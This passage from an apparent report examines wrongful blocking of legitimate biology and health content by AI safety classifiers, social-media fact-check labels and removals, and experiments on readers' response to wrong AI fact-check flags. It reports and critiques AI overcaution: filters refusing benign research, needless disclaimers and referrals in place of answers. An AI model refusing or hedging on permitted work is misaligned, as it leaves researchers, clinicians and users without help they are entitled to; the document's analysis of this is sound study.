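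A user who gets this fallback may still receive a good answer. But the Opus models have their own biology safeguards, and earlier Opus models were the strictest in LatchBio's tests. Opus could therefore also refuse a research question that falls back to it from Fable.

Anthropic illustrates the filter with a line that runs from clearly benign requests to clearly harmful ones, with dual-use requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, in between. The filter blocks everything beyond a boundary that Anthropic deliberately places inside the benign region. The strip between this boundary and the first dual-use requests is the *safety margin*. Requests in it are very likely harmless, but the filter blocks them in case a few are more harmful than they appear.

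The margin exists because the filter's designers treat missing a harmful request as far worse than blocking a harmless one, so a filter that blocks a harmless request within the margin is working as designed.

Anthropic set the wide margin at launch because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, including capabilities that person could not find elsewhere. Much legitimate research also looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom.

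According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users reported that harmless requests triggered Fable 5's safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

### What the 85% reduction measures

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of the filter. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them.

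In Anthropic's testing, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expected the biggest improvement for everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and said doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

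Anthropic later described the 85% figure differently. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says the filter fires 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covers all biology fallbacks, including those the company wanted. Neither figure gives the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, because an 85% reduction could start from any level.

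Neither figure shows how many harmful requests get through. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 950 on harmless requests and 50 on harmful ones, and the new filter causes 150, a drop of 85%. The new filter could still be catching all 50 harmful requests while blocking 100 harmless ones, in which case two-thirds of its blocks are still wrong. It could also be missing half of the harmful requests, blocking 25 of them and 125 harmless ones.

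Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement does not quantify "generally". Its account suggests that the company both moved the boundary to allow more (a shift in the criterion, in signal detection theory) and made the classifier better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones (a rise in d′). Without the rate of missed harmful requests before and after the change, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from each.

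Keeping a filter's gaps secret is reasonable because a list of them would help attackers. An overall miss rate would reveal much less. Marshall and colleagues published refusal rates on dangerous questions for all 52 models. They also reported that most models failed to refuse questions on one theme, but withheld the theme's name. Anthropic could likewise publish a miss rate without identifying the specific gaps.

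Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice within weeks and found that its refusals of dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on safe questions barely changed. Almost all refusals in the second test came from a filter in front of the model, which had produced none in the first. Only because the benchmark reports results for both kinds of question can readers tell that Google had become stricter about dangerous material with almost no effect on harmless questions, at least short ones.

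### Access for verified researchers

Filters usually work only from the text of a request, so developers are starting to check who the user is. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and sends queries about life sciences research and development to Opus, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users.

Biologists get access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. By September the program had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos was available only to a set of US organisations. By November life scientists could apply for access to Mythos's successor. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from these models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. This could deter laboratories with confidential results.

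OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers. It offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with it, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls.

These programs suit large institutions best. A company with a compliance department can document its biosafety controls, but a doctoral student at a small university may have no one to apply on her behalf. Researchers in many countries have also had to wait. Anthropic has made room for some smaller projects. It told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

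Safeguards hinder unverified scientists more in some fields than in others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than one point. But the test covers several sciences, and a small average drop can include a large loss for the few people whose work the filter blocks.

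Protein design gives a better idea of that loss. Anthropic reported in September that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets worked in the laboratory, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field. Scientists outside the program could not use the public version of the model for this work. They did have Opus models, which may not be much worse. On a later protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, but Anthropic ran Opus without its safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot switch off.

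### Was the strict launch justified?

Critics can argue that the launch filter affected honest people most, because they use the usual technical terms, while Anthropic itself warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. LatchBio's results support this argument, since most configurations refused legitimate tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones. Some researchers have described daily frustration with such refusals.

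An attacker can also use a different model. The least cautious model in BioTIER answered 95% of the dangerous questions, and anyone can download capable models with few restrictions. SecureBio concludes that as long as this is true, even the most robust safeguards "offer little practical security". On this view, the strict filter certainly hindered thousands of students, doctors and scientists, and may have had almost no benefit.

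The critics can add that the public had little means of checking this trade-off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff could do research that outsiders could not. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from the Mythos and Opus models and noted that the company's most capable model still blocked life science research. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but Fable 5 would still pass their biology research queries to Opus.

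Anthropic's best reply is that other models are not a substitute for Fable 5, which by the company's own assessment could give a malicious person help they could not get anywhere else. BioTIER does not contradict this, because it records only whether a model gives the requested information, not whether the answer is accurate or complete enough to act on. Answer quality matters because an expert model that answers one dangerous question well does more harm than a permissive model that answers all of them badly.

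The company also had to choose between releasing Fable 5 with a crude filter and waiting for a better one, which it says would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers would have gone without the model during that time, with no benefit to biologists. With the crude filter, a capable model still answered most of the blocked biology questions.

There is also evidence of actual misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers a report that the company published in September. The physician Gounder (2026) explains in *Anthropic report* that the company's report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. "Could have supported" is a low bar, and these cases do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon. But because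 the people involved were scientists, a filter that simply trusted users who sounded like experts would have been the wrong approach.

Much of this dispute depends on how long a leading model stays ahead. SecureBio estimates that the best closed models are about four months ahead of the best open ones. If that holds for biology, open models would have matched Fable 5's launch abilities by about October 2026, and blocking that level of help would have protected few people afterwards. This favours a strict filter at launch that the developer loosens on a schedule. Anthropic loosened its filter within two months, but mainly for medical and educational questions. For research, it has tied access to the user's identity rather than to time since launch.

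A broad block for the first weeks was therefore defensible if Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 was right. The lack of a miss rate is harder to defend, because without it readers cannot tell whether the improved filter still provides the protection that justified the wrongful blocks.

### When a disclaimer weakens a correct answer

A model can also answer a question and surround the answer with warnings and advice to see a doctor. Marshall and colleagues count a reply as an answer if it contains the specific information requested, however many disclaimers it includes. They count a reply that offers only generic or loosely related information as a refusal, even if it is long and polite. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line, with a separate label for replies that provide only safety education.

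This is a sensible way to separate answers from refusals, but it doesn't distinguish a correct answer with one useful warning from a correct answer that the reader can barely find. It also doesn't account for what the disclaimer is about.

Some disclaimers concern the reader's circumstances, and others cast doubt on the claim. Suppose the liver specialist from the hepatitis B example tells a chatbot about the WHO's new treatment threshold. The chatbot might confirm that she is right and add, truthfully, that other illnesses could still affect the decision for a particular patient. Or it might reply that guidelines vary and that she should consult a healthcare professional. Nothing in the second reply is false, but it makes a settled fact sound uncertain and refers a specialist to someone with her own training. It also avoids saying whether she is right, and a search for refusal phrases would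 probably miss that.

A parent who asks whether chlorphenamine is suitable for a one-month-old baby should be told that a pharmacist or doctor needs to confirm the dose. That advice is useless to a pharmacist who asks the same question and needs the dose itself. A chatbot often cannot tell which of them is asking, so it should give the full answer first and then name the specific risk. The parent still gets the warning, which takes the pharmacist a few seconds to read.

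Urgency also matters, because advice to seek care is most valuable when delay could do harm, and it loses that value if the chatbot gives it to everyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 health questions are urgent. One chatbot recommends seeing a doctor promptly in 48 of the urgent cases and 855 of the other 950. A second recommends it in the same 48 urgent cases but only 95 of the others. Both are equally safe for the people in danger, but only 5% of the first chatbot's recommendations go to someone with an urgent problem, compared with 34% of the second's. Users of the first chatbot therefore have good reason to skip the warning, including the 48 who need prompt care.

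A benchmark can accidentally encourage chatbots to add needless disclaimers. Zhang and colleagues define a *safe completion* as a reply that gives substantive, accurate information and also acknowledges potential risks. That standard is right for a question about a dangerous drug combination, but on harmless questions it would penalize a correct answer for lacking a warning. A developer who trained a model to score well would then get disclaimers on everything. In scoring, however, the team seems to have counted any partial or full answer, which avoids the problem.

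Even in an urgent case, a referral cannot replace an answer. The woman taking isotretinoin in Ryan and colleagues' test needed to contact a doctor quickly, but she also needed to know whether to stop the drug in the meantime, and GPT-4o did not give her consistent advice on that.

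## Platform labels and removals of medical and scientific posts

When a social network wrongly labels or removes a post, the mistake affects everyone who would have seen it, whereas a chatbot's wrongful refusal affects only the person who asked. The best-documented cases come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms used software, human moderators and outside fact-checkers to enforce rules against health misinformation. It is often hard to tell which of these made the mistake, and people still disagree about whether the most famous case was a mistake at all.

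### The BMJ's investigation of a vaccine trial

On 2 November 2021, *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran some sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Brook Jackson, who had worked there for two weeks, had given the journal dozens of internal documents, photos, recordings and emails. The article reported poor research practices, including mislabelled specimens and vaccines stored at the wrong temperature. It did not claim that the trial's overall findings were wrong.

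On 10 November the fact-checking company Lead Stories published a critical review of the article. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays Lead Stories to check posts. Lead Stories gave the article Facebook's mildest rating, "missing context", which is for content that may mislead without more information.

*Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022), written by two of the journal's editors, describes what readers then saw. Some could not share the article at all, and many others got a warning that it could mislead people. Facebook also told them that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the news feed. The administrators of one private group received a notice that a post linking to the article was "partly false", a harsher rating than the one Lead Stories had given.

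In an open letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, The BMJ called the fact check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". According to the letter's press release, *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*, the fact check identified no factual errors in the article. The fact check's web address nevertheless contained the phrase "hoax-alert".

Miller (2021), who wrote the fact check, replied in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* that "missing context" can apply to true content. The BMJ headline did not mention that Ventavia ran only three of the trial's 153 sites, and the article included no response from Ventavia, Pfizer or the US drug regulator. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) lists people who misread the article, including a French politician who cited it when he called for the vaccine's suspension. The Harvard epidemiologist Miguel Hernán also thought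 that the journal should have led with the number of sites, and that the data problems probably made the vaccine look worse than it was.

Some of the "context" was much less relevant. Lead Stories noted that Jackson had not expressed "unreserved support" for COVID vaccines, citing tweets she posted after the article came out, but her opinion of vaccines does not affect whether the documents were genuine.

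On this evidence, the article was accurate but its headline was easy to misread, so "missing context" was a defensible rating. The clearest wrongful flag in this case was the "partly false" label in Facebook's notices, because nobody had found anything false. Lead Stories' editor conceded that Facebook's messages about such labels can sound "overly aggressive and scary", but said his company could not change them.

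### Did the label reduce the article's audience?

Miller wrote that the label did not restrict traffic or visibility, and the Facebook rules that Lead Stories quoted seem to support him. But the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, reported in *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) that Meta showed "missing context" posts to fewer people, though it demoted them less strongly than false ones. Meta may have changed its practice between the two accounts.

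Lead Stories also argued that if the label was censorship, it had "failed miserably", because the article had received 123,770 likes, shares and comments on Facebook by late January 2022. The count was already above 120,000 on 18 November, eight days after the fact check, so the article gained fewer than 4,000 in the next ten weeks. These figures do not show whether the label reduced engagement, because news stories usually fade quickly anyway.

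The label was also a poor way to provide context. In late 2022, on average, only 3% of Facebook users clicked through from a fact-checker's label to see why the post was labeled. If the figure was similar a year earlier, few people who saw the label on the BMJ article read the explanation for it.

The journal had no independent body to appeal to. Meta said that ratings were the fact-checker's responsibility, and Lead Stories declined to change its rating. Coombes and Davies's *In trying to tackle fake news, Facebook is cracking down* (2022) adds that the Oversight Board refused the case because it did not rule on fact-checking labels. The label was still in place in late January 2022. In 2023, the Board recommended that a different fact-checker handle each appeal.

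### How one verdict spreads to many posts

Lead Stories rated one article, and Facebook's system then applied the rating to posts that shared it. Howard Kaplan, a retired dentist in Israel, received a warning even though he had shared the article on 3 November, a week before the fact check. Software can easily find such posts by searching for the article's web address.

Copied text and images are harder to match, because the software needs a threshold for how similar two posts must be. A strict threshold misses slightly altered copies, but with a loose one the software may label a doctor's post that quotes a false claim to correct it.

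Platforms have good reasons to use such software. Avaaz's *How Facebook can Flatten the Curve*, a report by a campaign group, describes a post claiming that gargling with salt water or vinegar helps rid the body of the coronavirus. Facebook took the post down after Avaaz reported it, but 2,611 copies stayed up, most of them without a warning. Human fact-checkers could not have kept up by checking the copies one at a time. *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* (2025), by the British charity Full Fact, reports that the charity checked 2,596 cases in its first six years in Meta's programme, slightly more than one a day.

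The software also copies fact-checkers' mistakes. Suppose fact-checkers issue 100 verdicts and two are wrong. If the software applies each verdict to the same number of posts, 2% of the labels are wrong. If people shared the two wrongly judged articles ten times as widely as the others, 20 of every 118 labels are wrong, or 17%. This is a realistic concern because Meta's system gives fact-checkers viral posts first. But correcting one verdict could remove thousands of wrong labels at once.

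Meta's software also identifies likely misinformation and adds it to a queue for fact-checkers. Posts in the queue may temporarily appear lower in people's feeds before anyone has judged them. Meta told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of the queue. It also said that most posts in the queue are not false, but gave no evidence for this.

If Meta is right, many accurate posts lose part of their audience because software flagged them as possible misinformation. Such demotions could be the most common way software penalises doctors' correct posts, but they are almost impossible to study from outside the company. Users could not appeal them, and many probably never knew their posts had been demoted.

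### Cochrane's account and posts

In autumn 2021 Instagram stopped users from tagging Cochrane, the publisher of systematic reviews. A notice said that Cochrane had "repeatedly posted" false content about COVID-19 or vaccines. Cochrane's spokesperson told Coombes and Davies that the block began in October, but Cochrane's *Trusted information needs to be protected on social media* dates it to November. Lead Stories, which had no part in the decision, reported the block to Meta on 10 November and later noted that it had ended on 23 November.

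The notice did not identify any false post, so nobody outside Meta can check what the accusation was based on. Stilgoe (2023), in *Viral Suppression*, could not find out why the block ended either. Cochrane suspected the cause was its review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. It thought software might have made the mistake, or people might have maliciously reported its posts. The case shows that a platform can penalise one of the most reliable sources in medicine, but it is weak evidence that an AI system misjudged a claim.

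Cochrane had three similar problems with individual posts, which Cochrane's *While guarding against misinformation on social media* describes:

| What Cochrane posted | What the platform did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| An Instagram post about its ivermectin review | Removed it | Instagram said in July 2022 that the post broke its guidelines |
| A tweet about winning a prize for its hydroxychloroquine review | Marked it as misleading and blocked replies, shares and likes | Cochrane does not report an outcome |
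| A YouTube video about research integrity in ivermectin reviews | Removed it | YouTube restored it after an appeal |

Cochrane's two statements give different dates for the removal of the Instagram post, August 2021 and early 2022, so Instagram took between five and eleven months to answer.

The clearest error is Twitter's flag on the tweet, which celebrated research that had helped to discredit a false claim. The prize was for trustworthy communication, and the judges praised a review that found hydroxychloroquine had no benefit that outweighed its side effects.

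All three posts concerned ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine, two drugs that were the subject of many false claims. This fits the idea that filters react to vocabulary and so make more mistakes on specialists' posts. But Cochrane does not report whether a person or a program made any of these decisions. Cochrane also publicised these cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how often this happened to its posts.

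### When the health authority is wrong

During the pandemic, platforms relied heavily on health authorities to decide what was false. Gigafact's *Does YouTube consider World Health Organization health advice* reports that YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said anything against WHO recommendations would violate the platform's policy. Meta kept a list of about 80 false claims to remove and relied on bodies such as the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to assess them.

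On 28 March 2020, the WHO wrongly stated in a Twitter "fact check" that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It called the opposite view "misinformation", as Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) note in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. The WHO held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, but it also spreads in aerosols, which are particles small enough to float across a room. The error mattered because handwashing does little against aerosols, whereas ventilation and well-fitting masks help a lot.

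On 6 July 2020, 238 scientists published an open letter arguing that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that infected people release the coronavirus in airborne particles. Three days later, the WHO replied that airborne transmission "has not been demonstrated". The WHO began promoting ventilation that November, acknowledged in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and clearly described the virus as airborne on one of its web pages in December 2021.

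*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) examines the reasoning behind the WHO's position. Members of one of the WHO's expert committees had published an article arguing against significant airborne spread, and critics replied that the article treated a lack of evidence for airborne spread as evidence against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same mistake when it checked claims from molecular biology. Because people were often infected at close range, the WHO also inferred that droplets were responsible. But aerosols also infect people mostly at close range, so this pattern could not show which was responsible.

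Greenhalgh and Jimenez both took part in this dispute, so their accounts are not neutral, but the WHO's own later statements support them on the main point.

In Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), the epidemiologist May Chu defends the WHO, saying it tends to be conservative because it wants to avoid publishing information that later proves incorrect. This caution may explain why the WHO was slow to accept airborne spread, but it does not justify the March statement. A cautious organisation would have said that there was not enough evidence yet, which was a reasonable view at the time.

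A platform that strictly applied the WHO's position in 2020 would have removed correct posts by aerosol scientists. There is no well-documented case of a platform doing so. The Oversight Board's example of a banned claim about transmission involves 5G technology. The dispute shows that platforms relied on a standard that was sometimes wrong, but it should not count as a case of wrongful removal.

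Meta had to change its position on at least two claims it had been removing, one about the origin of the virus and one about its death rate. Some posts it removed under the old rules may therefore have been reasonable, but the Oversight Board does not report how many or what they contained.

Even a correct entry on Meta's list could put accurate posts at risk. Meta asked one health authority about the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority said there was no evidence for this but noted cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in young men. A careless moderator or a crude classifier could mistake a cardiologist's correct post about myocarditis for the false claim.

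The Board recommended that Meta review the claims regularly and define "false" according to the best evidence available at the most recent review. Meta had never gone back to ask the health authorities whether the claims on its list were still false. Two weeks after the Board's opinion, the WHO ended the global emergency. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* concedes that the company's criteria for mass removal no longer applied.

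### What removal and appeal figures can show

Meta removed 27 million pieces of COVID-19 content from Facebook and Instagram between March 2020 and July 2022. It restored 1.3 million of them (4.8%) after appeals. The share restored could be far from the true error rate.

Many users never appeal, and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. If users had appealed 10% of the removals and Meta had reviewed all of those appeals, it would have reversed 48% of the decisions it reviewed. The total number of mistaken removals would then be about 13 million if the other removals were wrong equally often, or only the 1.3 million that Meta reversed if every user with a good case had appealed. The true number would probably lie between these, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

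An appeal also tests whether a post broke the platform's rules, not whether it was accurate. Meta's rules allowed jokes and some personal stories, so Meta could restore a false statement that was obviously a joke. It could also uphold the removal of an accurate statement that a health authority had wrongly called false.

The 4.8% figure is also limited because it is a share of removals, not of accurate posts. Suppose a platform has a million accurate posts about COVID-19 and removes 50 of them, along with 1,000 false posts. About 4.8% of its removals are wrong, but it has removed only 0.005% of the accurate posts. Now suppose specialists wrote 1,000 of the accurate posts, including 20 of the 50 that were removed. Specialists would lose 2% of their accurate posts, 400 times the overall rate, and the appeal figures would not show the difference.

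Misinformation was also rare. Meta estimated that in March 2022, posts that broke its rules on harmful misinformation received about 0.1% of US views of COVID-19 posts on Facebook, though the share would have been higher without removals. If one post in 1,000 broke the rules, only about 2% of the posts flagged by a checker with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would actually break them.

Companies have better data than they publish. In a case about a different policy, the Oversight Board learned that Facebook calculates separate error rates for human moderators and for automation, but Facebook refused to share them. Even those rates would not show how often correct health posts are wrongly labelled or removed if they combined health posts with nudity, spam and terrorism, because a filter could be excellent at recognising spam but poor at judging claims about immunology.

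Rates for health posts alone could still hide differences between languages. Meta had trained classifiers for COVID-19 misinformation in 19 languages and did not translate its detailed instructions for moderators. The Board thought this created a real danger of both wrongful removals and missed falsehoods. It asked Meta to publish quarterly figures for removals, appeals and restored posts, broken down by type of misinformation, country and language. Those figures would help, but a platform would also need to have specialists judge a random sample of experts' posts.

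### Speed, harm and experts who were wrong

The strongest argument for removing posts in an emergency is that gentler methods did not work well enough. The Oversight Board considered several. Fact-checkers were slow and could review only a small part of their queue. Demotion had little effect on people who followed many groups that spread misinformation. Meta also tried neutral labels, which linked to official information without judging the post, so a correct claim could not be wrongly labeled false. But Meta's research found that these labels had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation.

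The harm from false claims was also serious. The Board cites studies linking online misinformation to disregard for public health guidance and a lower likelihood of accepting a vaccine. Experts told the Board that misinformation on the platform fell substantially after Meta began removing it, but complained that Meta's secrecy made clear evidence hard to find. The Board concluded that during the emergency Meta was justified in removing false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, even though it would make some mistakes.

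Experts sometimes spread false or overstated claims. The Oversight Board's *COVID lockdowns in Brazil* (2022) concerned a state medical council's notice, which said that effective measures against COVID-19 included masks, distancing and vaccination, but "never lockdowns". The claim that lockdowns are never effective goes much too far, though they do great economic and psychological damage and doctors can reasonably argue that they are not worth it. Facebook left the notice up, and the Board agreed.

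Cochrane wants platforms to create some form of accreditation for sources that meet high standards of evidence. Accreditation would probably have prevented Cochrane's own problems, but it would also have protected the Brazilian council if it qualified, and perhaps not the chemists and engineers who were right about aerosols. Meta's treatment of politicians also suggests that exempting people because of their position is risky. Meta did not let fact-checkers review politicians' posts, and people in every region the Board consulted named politicians among the prominent spreaders of misinformation.

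A more limited form of accreditation would avoid most of these problems. Platforms could require a person with relevant training to review an accredited source's post before software labels, demotes or removes it. The medical council would still face a review, while Cochrane's prize announcement would almost certainly pass. Aerosol scientists could qualify through their published research, but this would protect them only if the reviewer was free to disagree with the WHO.

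## Experiments on how readers respond to wrong flags

A wrong label on a correct post does more harm if readers believe the label. To test whether they do, researchers can show some people a true claim with a wrong label and others the same claim with no label, then compare how many in each group believe the claim. Very few researchers have done this, and none appear to have used a claim by a doctor or scientist, though the closest experiment used political news.

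### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people in the United States the same 40 real political headlines before running their PolitiFact test. Half were true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

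The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. Some participants saw its answers below the headlines, some could click to reveal them, some saw fact-checks written by a person, and a control group saw only the headlines. ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but confirmed very few true ones:

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 | 13 | 4 |
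| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The wrong flags made people less likely to believe true headlines. Among participants who always saw ChatGPT's answers, belief in the four true headlines it had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the control group. The true effect could plausibly be from 7 to 19 points, and four headlines are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false did not fall significantly. Taken alone, these results show a clear harm from flagging true claims and no clear benefit from flagging false ones.

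Discernment, measured here as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones, fell by 4.5 points overall, a change small enough to be due to chance. The wrong flags, which covered a fifth of the true headlines, lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points, more than half of the drop. ChatGPT's "unsure" answers on two false headlines made people 9 points more likely to believe those headlines, which accounts for another 0.9 points.

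### Why the human fact-checks did better

The human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Belief in true headlines rose by almost 16 points, while belief in false ones barely changed.

This result does not show that readers trust people more than AI, because the researchers did not tell readers that a person had written the human fact-checks. The two sets of fact-checks also differed in accuracy. DeVerna wrote the human ones, which were all correct, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. Each human fact-check also opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True" and commented on the publisher's reputation.

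They also collected these responses between March and June 2024, at least a year after the others, because reviewers had asked for the comparison. By then, some readers may have learned elsewhere that a headline was true. The 18 points are therefore a rough estimate of how much clear, correct verdicts can achieve, whoever writes them.

They also suggest that a wrong flag lowers belief in a true claim by more than 12.75 points if the comparison is with the right verdict, which is fairer than comparing it with no verdict. If a confirmation raises belief by about 16 points and a wrong flag lowers it by about 13, a reader who sees the wrong flag is about 28 points less likely to believe the claim than one who sees the confirmation. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different headlines and years.

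The same reasoning applies to withheld verdicts. Belief in the 13 true headlines about which ChatGPT was unsure did not change significantly, but readers missed the increase in belief that a confirmation would probably have produced.

### Readers who ask for a verdict

People who consult a chatbot have chosen to ask, so they may be more like the participants who could click to see ChatGPT's answers. Those who looked at a wrong flag were about 17 points less likely to believe the headline than those who did not look. But those who looked at a correct flag on a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe it. Probably, people chose to see answers about headlines they were already inclined to believe and then ignored the verdict, so neither figure measures the effect of the answer.

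Outside experiments, people often ask AI about posts that are true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from X users asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, to check a post. Of the posts that Grok labeled either true or false, it labeled 51% true. The figure was 50% for health and medicine and 58% for science and climate.

Some of Grok's "false" verdicts were probably wrongful flags. Wack and Warren had another AI system, Perplexity, check a sample, and it disagreed with about a fifth of the "false" verdicts it could assess. Perplexity may have been wrong in some of these cases. In the others, someone who already doubted a true post got an answer that seemed to justify the doubt. Wack and Warren did not track what users believed afterwards.

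A user in this position is unlikely to find a correction below the post. Volunteers can write notes about posts through X's Community Notes, but the system never publicly displays notes that judge a post accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. Displaying them might help, since Wack and Warren cite experiments in which confirming accurate content strengthened belief in it.

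### Newer models

ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, and a current model with web search would probably confirm many more of the 20 true headlines. Readers would then see fewer wrong flags, but they might still believe the ones they saw.

Experiments with newer systems have mostly found benefits. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made the beliefs of 1,592 US participants more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) also found that AI replies made people's beliefs more accurate, for both true and false statements. Average gains like these can hide losses in accuracy on the claims that a system gets wrong. In the first study, the two bots agreed with human fact-checkers on 55% to 58% of a sample of posts, although the fact-checkers agreed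 with each other on only 64%.

Telling readers that a verdict comes from AI may not protect them from a wrong one. In three experiments with 3,978 people, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had been involved. Readers may be just as willing to accept an AI's mistakes. In the Grok experiment, however, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew which model had written them, but not to Perplexity's.

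A conversation could be more persuasive than a label. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version without safeguards was as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the ordinary version produced very similar results. A chatbot that mistakenly argued against a true medical claim might therefore convince people too, although the study tested deliberate persuasion rather than mistaken answers.

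Researchers trying to build a helpful system often remove its mistakes before testing it on people. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) dropped six of its 55 news items because its GPT-4o system had misjudged them. The 67 participants judged news 21% more accurately while using the system, but after four weeks their accuracy without it was about 15% lower than at the start. People who become worse at judging news unaided may also be less likely to notice a wrong flag, but the experiment could not test this because it included no wrong flags.

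### AI labels on statements by Donald Trump

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, tested labels on real statements by Trump, most of them false. The experiment showed 1,450 Republican respondents a simulated social network where fictional users endorsed the statements. Some posts carried a label from an AI, an independent fact-checker or other users.

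The labels reduced engagement (reactions, reposts and comments) with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%. AI labels did better than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect on these respondents.

Hegemann reports that labels helped respondents distinguish true statements from false ones. This result could hold even if engagement with true posts fell, as long as it fell by less than engagement with false posts. Engagement is also an imperfect sign of belief, because people sometimes comment on a post to say it is wrong.

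Hegemann studied how people respond to labels and set aside the labels' accuracy, so the experiment does not show what happens when an AI contradicts a true statement. It does suggest that some Republicans would take a wrong AI label more seriously than a wrong one from a professional fact-checker.

### Teaching readers how misinformation persuades

Readers who can judge claims for themselves depend less on a checker, but lessons about misinformation might also make them suspicious of accurate claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies that are common in false claims, including appeals to authority and to fear. Experts use these strategies too. For example, a cardiologist who correctly warns that untreated high blood pressure can kill is appealing to both authority and fear. One version of the briefing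 therefore included a reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false.

As noted earlier, a briefing with only the strategies reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's belief in true claims, while a fuller one that added the reminder improved its discernment. The strategies alone halved the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims. For GPT-4o-mini, they widened the gap from 0.77 to 1.61 points on a seven-point scale, and adding the reminder increased it to 2.06.

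The researchers then assigned 749 US adults to read one of the briefings or none. Each person rated seven true and 13 false claims about recent events. Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 out of seven in every group, so even the strategies without the reminder did not make people detectably more cynical about true claims.

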